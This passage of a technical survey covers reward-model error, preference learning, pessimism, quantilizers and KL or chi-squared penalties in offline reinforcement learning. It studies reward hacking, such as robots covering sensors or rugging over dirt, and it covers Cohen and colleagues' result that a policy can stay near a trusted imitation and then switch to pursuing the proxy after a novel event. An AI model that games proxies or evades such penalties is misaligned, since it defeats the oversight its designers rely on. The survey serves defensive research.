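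Both answers are about the same quantity. Suppose a designer trains a *reward model*, a network that predicts rewards from labelled examples. Let $\hat r$ be its prediction, $r$ the true reward, and $\epsilon$ the average error over the data:

$$\epsilon\;=\;\sum_{s,a} d^{D}(s,a)\,\big|\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)\big|$$

A policy $\pi$ visits each state-action pair at most $C_\pi$ times as often as the data does, where $C_\pi$ is the coverage ratio from the first section. The error in the policy's estimated value is therefore limited by

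$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\;\le\;H\,C_\pi\,\epsilon$$

The first camp would lower $C_\pi$ for harmful policies by adding harmful behaviour to the data, so that the learner can tell how bad these policies are. The second would use only policies for which $C_\pi$ is already low.

### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low average test error in a reward model guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can be that accurate and still lead to a bad policy.

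Suppose people have labelled 10,000 transitions from the cleaning room, and the robot lays a rug over dirt in ten of them. The reward model matches the true reward except that it gives 2 points instead of 0 for covering dirt. Its average error is only 0.002, so it would do very well in any test on similar data. But a policy that maximises the learned reward covers all four patches, which earns 8 points from the model and a true reward of 0.

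If the robot had laid rugs in 2,000 of the transitions, the same mistake would have raised the average error to 0.4, and somebody would have noticed. The average error would have been zero if the robot had never laid a rug, whatever the model predicted for rugs.

More generally, if rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a bad policy visits only state-action pairs that together make up less than $\epsilon$ of the data, a reward model can assign the maximum reward to all of those pairs and still have an average error below $\epsilon$. Ruling this out requires a very accurate model. In Osei's room, data spread evenly over all 24,300 pairs gives each pair a share of about 0.00004, so the average error must be smaller than that to rule out an error of 1 on even one pair.

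Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems persist when training also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, as is common with language models. Their negative results concern the worst case, so they show that a misleading reward model can exist but not how often ordinary training would produce one.

### One lucky comparison

Chance alone can produce one fairly often. Developers commonly train language models on *preference data*, in which a person sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, analysed what happens when a bad response is rare in such data. They use the standard Bradley–Terry model of human choice, under which the probability of preferring response $y^1$ to $y^0$ is

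$$P(y^1\succ y^0)\;=\;\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y^1)-r(y^0))}}$$

When the true rewards differ by 1, people pick the worse response about 27 per cent of the time.

A dataset might compare a good response A with a mediocre response B many times, but with a bad response C only once. If C happens to win its only comparison, a learner that simply fits the data will rank C above A. The usual training objectives don't account for how little evidence there is.

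Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can happen to several widely used methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In their construction the best option makes up more than half of the data. Even so, with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{e(1+e)}\;\approx\;0.1$$

the learned policy falls more than 0.15 short of the best available policy, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The number is easier to understand as a product. If an option should appear about once in the dataset, the chance that it appears exactly once is at least $1/e$, or 37 per cent, and $1/(1+e)$ is the 27 per cent chance that people then choose wrongly.

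More examples of the bad response would help here. If people compared C with A eleven times, C would win most of the comparisons only about 5 per cent of the time. Removing C would also have prevented the lucky win, but a learner with no evidence about C still needs a rule for scoring it.

The usual rule is to keep the trained model close to the initial one. Rashidinejad and Tian show that this doesn't prevent the failure, because the initial model and the dataset can differ. In their example, the initial model chooses evenly among the three options, so it produces C a third of the time. Staying close to that model doesn't keep the policy near the responses that people have compared. The second camp's argument holds only if the learner stays close to the *data*.

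A rare but good response can also lose its only comparison by chance. It then looks worse than it is, and training can harm a model that was already producing it. Deleting bad behaviour would not prevent this. Rashidinejad and Tian prove a similar result for this case, with a loss of more than 0.1.

### Marking down what the data does not cover

The learner can instead assume that reward is low where evidence is missing. This is pessimism again, applied to the reward model rather than to the value of actions.

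Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, propose a method called PET. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the practice of training a reward model on human preferences and then training a policy to score well on it.) They start from an ordinary reward model $r$ and a simple way of exploiting it, which is to draw $n$ responses from a base model and keep the one that $r$ scores highest. Call this best-of-$n$ policy $\pi_r$, and let $V_r(\pi)$ be the average score that $r$ gives to a policy's responses. PET then adjusts the reward model to minimise

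$$V_r(\pi_r)-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\;+\;\beta\,L(r)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy that imitates the responses in the dataset, $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the recorded preferences, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that second part.

The first part lowers the scores of the model's highest-scoring responses relative to ordinary ones. If many people preferred something like the current top response, lowering its score makes the model worse at predicting their choices, and $L(r)$ pushes the score back up. If no recorded comparison includes a similar response, $L(r)$ doesn't counteract the drop, and the score falls until another response becomes the highest-scoring. The process then repeats with that response.

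Training two networks against each other is often unstable. Xu and colleagues avoid much of this instability because their opponent needs no training. Selecting by $r$ gives the highest score on $r$ of any best-of-$n$ policy, so the method can construct the opponent from the current reward model at every step.

On a standard task of summarising online posts, best-of-$n$ selection beat human-written summaries 32.0 per cent of the time with the original reward model and 39.2 per cent with the pessimistic one. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy on the pessimistic model without any penalty for drifting from the data. It drifted a long way and still did about as well as the leading methods, or better. But they measured drift by how much the *frequencies* of responses changed. A policy that always gives a response seen once in a thousand responses has drifted far by this measure without producing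 anything new, so the result need not contradict the idea that safety means staying near the data.

As is common in offline learning, the guarantee is that selecting by the pessimistic reward does about as well as selecting by any other reward, provided the dataset covers the policy that the other reward would produce. The data must therefore contain good behaviour, but it need not contain every kind of bad behaviour, because the method generates its own suspicious examples and lowers their rewards. It can't tell whether these examples are actually bad, so it will also lower the reward of a good response that nobody has compared with another.

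Another approach is to train several reward models and be cautious where they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of doing this are special or approximate cases of one formula. If $p$ is the distribution of rewards that a response might deserve, the pessimistic score is

$$\tilde r\;=\;-\beta\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

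Suppose half of the reward models score a response at 0 and half score it at 3. Its average score is 1.5, but with $\beta=1$ its pessimistic score is about 0.64, so it ranks below a response that every model scores at 1. The pessimistic score is close to the average when $\beta$ is very large and close to the lowest score from any model when $\beta$ is near zero.

This works only if the models' predictions differ in situations the data doesn't cover. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If every recorded cost is zero, five cost models may all predict zero for a collision that is absent from the data, and the formula would not make the agent more cautious.

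### Adding the limit afterwards

Broad data also appeals to the first camp because nobody has to define harm before collecting it. In *A Simple Reward-Free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Miryoosefi and Jin (2021) show how to impose constraints on a policy using data that an agent collected without a reward. Their method works with any reward-free explorer that comes with a guarantee, and the constraints add very little to the amount of data it needs.

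In the simplest case, the designer wants the robot to work fast and break a vase in at most 10 per cent of episodes. The planner combines the two aims into one reward, the task score minus a weight times the number of broken vases, and uses the stored data to find the best policy for it. It then raises the weight if that policy breaks too many vases, or lowers it if the policy breaks fewer than allowed, and searches again. The result is a mixture of the policies it found. If a fast policy breaks a vase in 30 per cent of episodes and a careful one never does, the robot can use the fast policy in a third of episodes and stay exactly at the limit.

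Every step of this procedure depends on estimating how many vases a policy would break, so the data must include some breakages, as it must for Huang and colleagues' explorer. If a planner without such data assumed zero breakages, every policy would appear to meet the limit, and the weight would fall until it had no effect.

### Harm that happens only in a model

The first camp's argument requires the learner to have examples of harm, but nobody has to be hurt to produce them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method in which people judge imagined behaviour.

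The method starts with a model of how the environment responds to actions, trained on existing data. It uses this model to generate short hypothetical episodes, and a person assigns rewards to what they show. A reward model learns from these judgements. An agent acts in the real environment only after the reward model has been trained.

ReQueST searches for the most informative episodes. Some are those with the highest predicted reward. If the person strongly dislikes one of these, the reward model has made a mistake that can be corrected before it leads to reward hacking. Others have the lowest predicted reward and give the model clear examples of failure. The method also looks for episodes on which several reward models disagree, and for ones unlike any it has shown before.

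Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simple navigation task and a car-racing game. The reward models learned to detect unsafe states and transferred better to new starting conditions than those from earlier methods. The users were simulated, so the results don't show how well real people judge imagined episodes.

ReQueST separates two things a learner might need to know about harm: what leads to it, and that it is bad. People can teach the learner that an outcome is bad without any damage occurring, but the learner has to get what leads to that outcome from the data. A model trained on a robot that never touched a vase may generate an episode in which the robot passes straight through one, and a person watching would see nothing wrong. This is a smaller problem when the danger is visible in advance. A person needs only a reasonable picture of a car off the road to judge that it has left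 the road, and a model can generate that picture from data that contains no crash.

### Two experiments with mostly safe data

Two sets of experiments have varied how much harm the data contains, and at first sight they disagree.

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) trains a simulated robot to reach a series of goals without touching hazards or vases, using only camera images. The method, also called FOSP, trains a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state, the reward and the cost of each action. The policy learns largely from sequences of up to 15 steps that the world model generates.

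The standard dataset had 600 episodes, a third each from a policy trained to avoid costs, a policy trained for reward alone, and random actions. After offline training on this mixture, FOSP earned a reward of 8.1 per episode at a cost of 7.5. A comparison learner that ignored costs earned 9.5 at a cost of 367. The harmful examples therefore did not protect a learner that did not use their cost labels.

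Cao and colleagues then varied the proportions of safe and unsafe episodes, with five training runs for each dataset. Training on safe episodes alone produced a policy with high reward and very frequent violations. Training on unsafe episodes alone produced a policy that caused little harm but earned little reward. If the policies had simply copied their data, the one trained on safe episodes would have been the more careful.

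They attribute the reversal to the world model's predictions. A network trained only on zero costs predicts zero everywhere, so driving through a hazard carries no predicted cost, and the policy takes the shortest route to the goal. After training on unsafe episodes alone, the world model generates so many dangerous states that the policy cannot complete the task.

Adding random episodes to safe ones lowered the cost during offline training, and adding them to unsafe ones raised the reward. Acting at random is the simplest form of reward-free exploration, so this is direct evidence that reward-free data can make a later policy safer. However, every transition had a correct cost label. The random episodes also contained both costly behaviour and harmless states that the safe policy never visited, and either could have improved the world model.

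Cao and colleagues also used a physical robot arm, and deliberately recorded collisions with obstacles in 50 of its 200 training episodes. On three altered versions of the task, with a new obstacle shape, a new target or more obstacles, the arm still hit something in 50 to 60 per cent of tests, so examples of harm do not necessarily help an agent avoid a slightly different danger. Further training on the altered tasks reduced the collision rate to between 20 and 30 per cent.

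The second set of experiments comes from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Its method, FOCAL, has no world model. It trains a *hazard critic* on recorded transitions to estimate the worst violation that will follow an action if the agent then behaves as safely as it can. A second network, the actor, imitates recorded actions with small adjustments. Where the critic predicts that the agent can stay safe, the adjustments increase expected reward; elsewhere, they reduce the expected violation. Training leaves a recorded action out of the actor's examples if it looks unsafe in a state that was still safe, so the critic can learn from harmful actions that the actor never copies.

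The adjustments are small by design. In a safe state, the action $\hat a^\star$ that the actor is trained towards stays within a fixed distance of the recorded action $a$:

$$\lVert \hat a^\star-a\rVert\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_r L_r$$

$\lambda_r$ sets how strongly the actor pursues reward, and $L_r$ is the steepest rate at which the estimated reward changes with the action. To choose an action, the trained agent generates 16 candidates, discards those the critic classifies as unsafe, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward.

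Keswani and colleagues tested what happens when violations are scarce by retraining FOCAL on only the 20 per cent of episodes with the lowest cost. They used three tasks in which a simulated body earns reward for moving forwards and incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit. Returns are scaled so that 0 is the worst episode in the dataset and 1 is the best.

| Task | Average cost of kept episodes | Return, all data | Return, kept data | Policy's cost, kept data |
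|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10.5 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Hopper | 18.9 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Half-cheetah | 10.8 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0 |

Policies trained on either dataset caused no violations in testing. Training on the low-cost episodes made the ant and the hopper much slower but hardly affected the half-cheetah. Some of this loss could come from having a fifth as much data. But when Keswani and colleagues used a different selection of tasks and trained on a quarter of the episodes, chosen without regard to cost, the return fell by at most 0.08. The half-cheetah, which was in both experiments, did slightly better with the low-cost fifth (0.94) than with the arbitrary quarter (0.90). The ant and the hopper probably slowed down because their lowest-cost episodes were also the slow ones.

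### What each learner does outside its data

FOSP seems to show that a learner must see harm to avoid it, and FOCAL doesn't show the opposite, because the episodes it kept still contained harm. The cost limit was 10 per episode, and on all three tasks the average kept episode exceeded it, so the hazard critic still had plenty of examples to learn from. Keswani and colleagues could not run a stricter test, because fewer than 3 per cent of the original episodes had no cost at all. They point out that they tested reduced exposure to violations, not its absence.

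The learners also differ in what they do outside their data, which explains much of the remaining difference. FOSP's policy trains in states that its world model generates, some of which no recorded episode contains. In those states, the only information about cost is the network's prediction, which will be zero if the network was trained on zeros. FOSP penalises departures from recorded actions, but this only restrains the choice of action in a given state, and a series of slightly unusual actions can still lead to states outside the data. FOCAL learns its values from recorded transitions and keeps its actions close to recorded ones, so it relies on such predictions less often.

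The tasks may matter as much as the learners. An agent that imitates slow runners also runs slowly, so it obeys a speed limit without having to learn the limit. In FOSP's task, however, hazards can lie between the robot and its goal, and an agent that copies safe routes imperfectly may drive into one.

Li and colleagues ran the test most relevant to the second camp. They deleted all costly transitions, and one pessimistic learner then met the cost limit on nine of 16 datasets. That is better than FOSP's result would suggest but worse than the theory predicts, so staying inside safe data seems to give partial protection when the boundary is only approximate.

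A learner that has seen harm can still fail to predict it. Keswani and colleagues checked their hazard critic after training on full datasets with many violations. On the three tasks where the trained agent still committed violations, the critic had classified as safe between 12.5 and 25.7 per cent of the steps that preceded one. The first camp's learner can therefore misjudge familiar dangers, although the second camp's learner can still drift into a danger it hasn't seen.

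If a learner has a correct cost signal, the evidence favours including some harmful behaviour in its data, especially if it plans with a world model. The most dangerous combination in these experiments was safe data and a learner that extrapolates freely from it. The case for using only harmless data is stronger when nobody can label the harm correctly, because the learner then learns from harmful examples how to do something without learning that it is bad. Neither FOSP nor FOCAL was tested in that situation.

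### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would use one task, such as FOSP's navigation task, and train every learner on the same three datasets of equal size. The first would contain only safe episodes, with no costs. The second would replace a tenth of these with random episodes from which every costly transition had been deleted. The third would include the same random episodes intact, with some safe episodes removed to keep the size equal. Comparing the first two would show the value of varied behaviour, and comparing the last two would show the value of harmful examples, two things that FOSP's random data mixed together.

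The three learners should differ in how they treat unfamiliar states. The first would trust a world model's predictions. The second would use the same model but subtract a penalty where several copies of it disagree, as Cao and colleagues did for one of their comparison methods. The third would stay close to recorded behaviour without a world model. If an agent must have seen harm to avoid it, all three should be safest with the intact random episodes. If staying inside the data is enough, the third learner should be equally safe with all three datasets, and the penalty should restore at least some of the safety lost by trusting the world model.

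Each combination would then need a second run with a wrong goal, for instance a reward for crossing hazards and a cost signal that misses half of them. The intact episodes would show the learner where the hazards are and how to reach them, while the remaining cost labels would still penalise going there. The two camps make opposite predictions about this run. Researchers should also record how often each policy leaves its data and what cost the learner predicted at each collision, because a low total cost could come from recognising the hazards or from never going near them.

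## Does the method of steering decide whether variety is dangerous?

Steering is any step that turns reward-free data, or a model trained on it, into behaviour aimed at a stated goal. Pessimistic learning is one method. A designer can also penalise a policy for moving away from ordinary behaviour, condition it on a particular score, or train a model that takes any reward as an input. Variety in the data affects these methods differently.

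In an invented example, a cleaning robot has four routines, and its dust sensor supplies the proxy reward. The robot can get a perfect reading by covering the sensor, but its owner would rather it stayed idle than did this.

| Routine | True score | Proxy score | Share of narrow data | Share of broad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 1 | 0.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Clean half of it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
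| Stand idle | 0 | 0 | 5% | 25% |
| Cover the sensor | −0.5 | 1 | 0% | 25% |

A sufficiently pessimistic learner maximises the proxy using only behaviour found in the data. It always cleans when trained on the narrow data, for a true score of 1, but always covers the sensor when trained on the broad data, for a true score of −0.5.

A gentler method starts from the mix of routines in the data, called the *base distribution*, and shifts it towards higher proxy scores. It might multiply each routine's share by $e^{\text{proxy}/0.5}$ and rescale the shares to total 100 per cent. This raises the average true score from 0.825 to 0.907 with the narrow data but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.163 with the broad data, which is far less damage than full maximisation does.

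Now suppose the owner wants to paint the ceiling and wants the robot to cover its sensor first. Only the broad data contains that routine, so only it can serve the new goal.

The method of steering therefore changes how much harm the broad data does, although both methods do worse on it with this proxy. Which property of the data matters depends on the method. With some methods, it is enough that a harmful behaviour occurs at all, while with others the risk depends on how often it occurs or on the score it received.

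### Sampling from the best part of the data

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a *quantilizer*, which stops short of picking the best option it can find. MIRI announced the idea in *New paper* (2015). The motivating example is an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

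A quantilizer ranks all the available actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, and draws an action at random from that part. Let $b(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. Actions inside the top fraction get $Q(a)=b(a)/q$, those outside get zero, and an action on the boundary gets something in between. So $Q(a)$ never exceeds $b(a)/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

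$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\;=\;\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a b(a)\,c(a)\;=\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_b[c]}{q}$$

This holds even if the designer doesn't know the cost. If a policy that samples from the base distribution covers the sensor once in 10,000 runs, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ covers it at most once in 100, however highly the proxy rates that action. Best-of-$n$ selection satisfies the same kind of bound, because it can only choose an action it has drawn, and the chance of drawing $a$ is at most $n\,b(a)$.

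Frequency therefore matters for a quantilizer, whereas in Li and colleagues' theory of pessimism a single well-supported path to harm was enough. If a reward cuts rug-laying to about a third, as in the earlier estimate for Osei's room, the quantilizer's bound on the resulting harm also falls to about a third.

With the four routines and the broad data, keeping the top three quarters by proxy score raises the average true score from the base of 0.25 to 0.333, because the robot no longer stands idle. Keeping the top half brings the average back to 0.25, and keeping the top quarter leaves only sensor-covering. With the narrow data, tightening the selection does no harm at any setting.

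The bound applies to whatever the quantilizer samples as a unit. If the robot samples each of forty steps separately with $q=0.5$, a particular sequence of actions can become up to $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) times as likely. The robot has to sample whole episodes to keep the factor at 2. This works poorly with reward-free data because a good episode may never occur there from start to finish. A learner that recombines parts of episodes can still use such data, but it loses the quantilizer's guarantee.

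### Penalties for distance from a base distribution

A more common method is to subtract a penalty for differing from the base distribution. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/b)$ over the policy's own choices. When the robot makes a single choice among routines, the policy that maximises the proxy minus $\lambda$ times this divergence is

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;b(a)\,e^{\tilde r(a)/\lambda}$$

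The gentler method in the opening example is this formula with $\lambda=0.5$. Since the proxy scores lie between 0 and 1, no routine's share can grow by more than a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, so a rare behaviour stays fairly rare. If scores add up over a long episode, the factor can be much larger unless the designer strengthens the penalty to match.

*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For example, among ordinary human drivers, a higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys. Self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind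 them never got on.

Under this definition, the same reward can be a good proxy on one dataset and useless on another. In the opening example, the correlation between the sensor reading and the true score is 0.99 over the narrow data but −0.03 over the broad data. A designer looking at the narrow data would have good reason to trust the sensor, whereas anyone who had the broad data and knew the true scores could see the problem.

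The correlation also determines how far a policy can safely move. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, $\pi_b$ the base policy, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{\tilde r}$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under it. With $J$ as the average reward per step, *Correlated Proxies* proves that

$$\frac{J(\pi;r)-J(\pi_b;r)}{\sigma_r}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi;\tilde r)-J(\pi_b;\tilde r)}{\sigma_{\tilde r}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

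Here $\chi^2$ is the average of $d^{\pi}/d^{\pi_b}$ over the policy's own steps, minus 1. It resembles the coverage ratio, but uses an average instead of the maximum. For a robot that always cleans, the narrow data gives a $\chi^2$ of 0.43, and the theorem guarantees that the true score rises by at least 0.13, while the actual gain is 0.175. The theorem requires a positive correlation and a policy that never leaves the base policy's support, so it gives no guarantee for the broad data, or for covering the sensor with the narrow data.

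*Correlated Proxies* recommends this measure over the KL divergence because it reacts more strongly to rare behaviour. Always choosing a routine that makes up 0.1 per cent of the base distribution costs 6.9 in KL divergence and 999 in $\chi^2$. If the routine is a thousand times rarer, the KL divergence only doubles, to 13.8, while $\chi^2$ rises to almost a million. (The recommended penalty uses the square root of $\chi^2$, which still grows about 32-fold.)

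It also matters whether the penalty compares the actions a policy chooses or the states it visits. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy partly rewards saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time chooses nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states captures this drift. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

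| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty gave very poor results in all three environments. The penalty on visits improved on the base policy in all three, while the penalty on actions clearly improved on it only in traffic. These results use the best strength for each type of penalty, which would be harder to find without the true reward.

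The experiments used one sensible base policy per environment, such as a model of human driving, so they don't test what happens as the base policy becomes more varied. The agents also kept interacting with their environment during training, and *Correlated Proxies* leaves offline learning to future work. For data from an explorer, neither a strong nor a weak penalty looks attractive, because a strong one keeps the policy close to aimless behaviour and a weak one lets it adopt whichever of the explorer's behaviours score highest on the proxy.

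### When the base is an imitation of someone trustworthy

In practice, the base policy is often a network that imitates people the designer trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to this network and still behave very differently from those people.

The problem appears even with a single choice. Suppose a trusted person never covers the sensor, but the imitation gives covering it a probability of one in a thousand because nothing has ruled it out. A policy that covers the sensor once in a thousand runs matches the imitation here, so it incurs no penalty, even though its KL divergence from the trusted person's policy is infinite.

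Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the human behaviour it has observed and favours the shorter ones. Take a program that predicts the humans well. Now change it so that after some event that has never happened before, it switches to pursuing the proxy as effectively as it can. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so no data favours the original. If the change takes $\Delta$ extra bits to write down, the imitator must satisfy

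$$\text{weight of changed program}\;\ge\;2^{-\Delta}\times\text{weight of original}$$

An agent can wait for the event and then follow the changed program, and the total divergence will be roughly $\Delta$ bits no matter how many steps the agent continues for. Pursuing a simple reward takes a short program, so $\Delta$ can be small.

Collecting more human data helps surprisingly little, because there is always some simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

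This result gives variety a role that the four routines leave out. When records show trusted people acting in many unusual situations, the imitator has less to guess, even if the benefit comes slowly. An explorer's records also include unusual situations, but nobody trusts what the explorer did in them. If the explorer covered the sensor in a thousand different rooms, the imitator would learn that covering the sensor is normal in those rooms.

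A different measure of distance would not necessarily help. *Total variation* is the largest difference in the probability of any event under two policies. If it is limited to 1 per cent, a policy may still do anything in 1 per cent of runs, which Cohen and colleagues point out is bad even with a perfect imitation. They propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, which avoids the problem in theory, but they could not test it because the exact version takes too much computation to run. Neural networks may also behave differently from the ideal imitator. In Cohen and colleagues' own experiment, a language model trained with a KL penalty exploited its base model's tendency to give simple behaviour some probability, and the results were bad but far from catastrophic.

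### Asking for a score or a goal

Another family of methods, which includes the Decision Transformer from Li and colleagues' experiments, predicts actions from a requested score instead of maximising a reward. If the network behind such a method learned its data perfectly, its policy for a requested score $g$ would be

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)\;\propto\;b(a\mid s)\,P(g\mid s,a)$$

that is, each action's share in the data multiplied by how often the score followed it.

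When trained on the broad data, the robot covers the sensor if the owner asks for a reading of 1 and cleans the room if the owner asks for 0.8. It also cleans the room at 0.8 when trained on the narrow data, so the extra variety does no harm for that request. But the owner has to know that actual cleaning gives a reading of 0.8, and someone who trusts the sensor will ask for 1. The narrow data contains no run with a reading of 1, so the network's response to that request depends on how it extrapolates.

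With the broad data, asking for "at least 0.8" produces an equal mix of cleaning and covering, as does a quantilizer that keeps the top half. More generally, asking for a score above any threshold amounts to quantilizing the recorded behaviour, provided the network has learned the data well and scores don't depend on luck.

When outcomes depend on luck, asking for a high score can favour gambling. For example, a careful route might always score 0.8, while a shortcut past the vases scores 1 in half of its runs and breaks a vase in the other half. Every run with a score of 1 used the shortcut, so a robot asked for a score of 1 always takes it and breaks a vase half the time. Removing the shortcut from the data would prevent this, but making it rarer would not, because it would still account for every run with a perfect score.

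With this method, the ordinary habits in the data also fill in whatever the owner forgot to specify in the request. If the robot knocked over a plant in a tenth of the recorded runs that scored 0.8, and the network copies those runs faithfully, it will knock over a plant a tenth of the time. Narrow data with good habits is therefore an advantage here, though it makes the robot somewhat less flexible. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) write in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* that sequence models trained on demonstrations tend to reproduce the demonstrated policies and to struggle with unseen tasks.

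An owner can specify a goal state instead of a score, for example the robot standing by the door with an empty dustbin. This avoids relying on a faulty sensor if the description of the state includes everything that matters, such as where the dirt went. However, it doesn't specify how the robot should reach that state. A network that copies the data takes a familiar route, but a learner rewarded for arriving quickly may take one that nobody would choose. Tirinzoni and colleagues saw a mild version of this with a simulated humanoid. Agents trained by TD3, one per pose, reached the poses faster than the general model described below, but people judged the general model's movements more human-like for 69 per cent of the poses and TD3's for 6 per cent.

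### How a reward becomes a task vector

A *behavioural foundation model* is an agent trained on reward-free data. Given a new reward, it returns a policy without further training. It comes closest to the original goal of reward-free exploration, and it also makes the broadest range of behaviour available on request.

The method rests on separating visits from rewards, as in the formula for a policy's value at the start of this report. For a policy $\pi$, the *successor measure* $M^{\pi}(s'\mid s,a)$ counts the expected future visits to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The value of the action under any reward is then

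$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a)\;=\;\sum_{s'}M^{\pi}(s'\mid s,a)\,r(s')$$

A model that knew $M^{\pi}$ for many policies could evaluate all of them for a new reward by simple addition. A complete table would be far too large, so the *forward-backward* method, which Tirinzoni and colleagues build on, compresses it. A network $F$ summarises where a policy goes from a given state and action, and a network $B$ summarises each state as a destination. Both produce lists of $d$ numbers, and training adjusts them so that

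$$M^{\pi_z}(s'\mid s,a)\;\approx\;F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the data. The *task vector* $z$ is another list of $d$ numbers, and each $z$ has its own policy $\pi_z$. During training, the program draws many task vectors at random and improves the policy for each.

When a designer supplies a reward $r$, the model computes its task vector by averaging over a sample of $n$ states:

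$$z_r\;=\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(s_i)\,B(s_i)$$

It then chooses the action with the highest value of $F(s,a,z_r)^{\top}z_r$. For a goal state $g$, the vector is $B(g)$, and for a demonstration it is the average of $B$ over the demonstrated states. In Tirinzoni and colleagues' humanoid experiments, labelling the states with a reward, computing the vector and running the policy for an episode took about 12 seconds in total.

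This calculation treats a reward for breaking vases the same way as a reward for avoiding them. Because the average is linear, if one reward gives the vector $z$, its negation gives $-z$. The usual training procedure draws task vectors from all over a sphere, which contains the opposite of every vector in it. A model trained to protect vases is therefore also trained, as far as its data allows, to smash them. In the ideal case, with unlimited $d$ and full coverage, the method finds the best policy for every reward, including harmful ones.

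A designer could screen the requests and refuse openly harmful ones, such as a reward for breaking vases. But screening would miss a wrong reward that looks reasonable, such as a dust sensor's reading.

Gaps in the data limit these models too, though not always safely. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) found that a forward-backward model overestimates the value of actions missing from its data, for every task. In one test, Jeen removed every leftward movement from the data of a simple maze. The ordinary model reached neither of two goals, while a version that lowered its value estimates for missing actions reached both. Its advantage grew as the dataset shrank. This is the same pessimism as before, applied to all tasks, and it also fails to guard against harmful behaviour that the data covers well.

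### Tying the policies to human motion

Tirinzoni and colleagues wanted a simulated humanoid with 69 controls to move sensibly, which random exploration is unlikely to achieve. They therefore gave the model 8,902 recordings of people moving, about 29 hours in total. The recordings contain body positions but no actions, so the model could not simply copy them and also had to practise in the simulator for 30 million steps.

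Their method, FB-CPR, first turns each recording into a task vector by averaging $B$ over its states. A further network, the *discriminator* $D$, then learns to distinguish human states from those that the model's own policies produce. It receives the task vector along with the state, so it checks whether a policy resembles the recording that belongs to that vector, rather than human motion in general. The policy maximises

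$$F(s,a,z)^{\top}z\;+\;\alpha\,Q_D(s,a,z)$$

where $Q_D$ is the expected future total of $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, a bonus for states that look human to the discriminator. This bonus works as a KL penalty between the states and task vectors of the policies and those of the recordings. It acts during training, so the designer doesn't have to add anything when requesting a task.

On 45 reward tasks, FB-CPR earned on average 61 per cent as much reward as TD3, which trained from scratch for each task. Fifty people who compared clips of the two judged that they solved the tasks about equally often, but rated FB-CPR as more human-like in 83 per cent of cases and TD3 in 4 per cent. Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute this difference in human-likeness to underspecified rewards. A reward for moving forwards doesn't rule out flailing arms, and FB-CPR gets the missing information from the human recordings.

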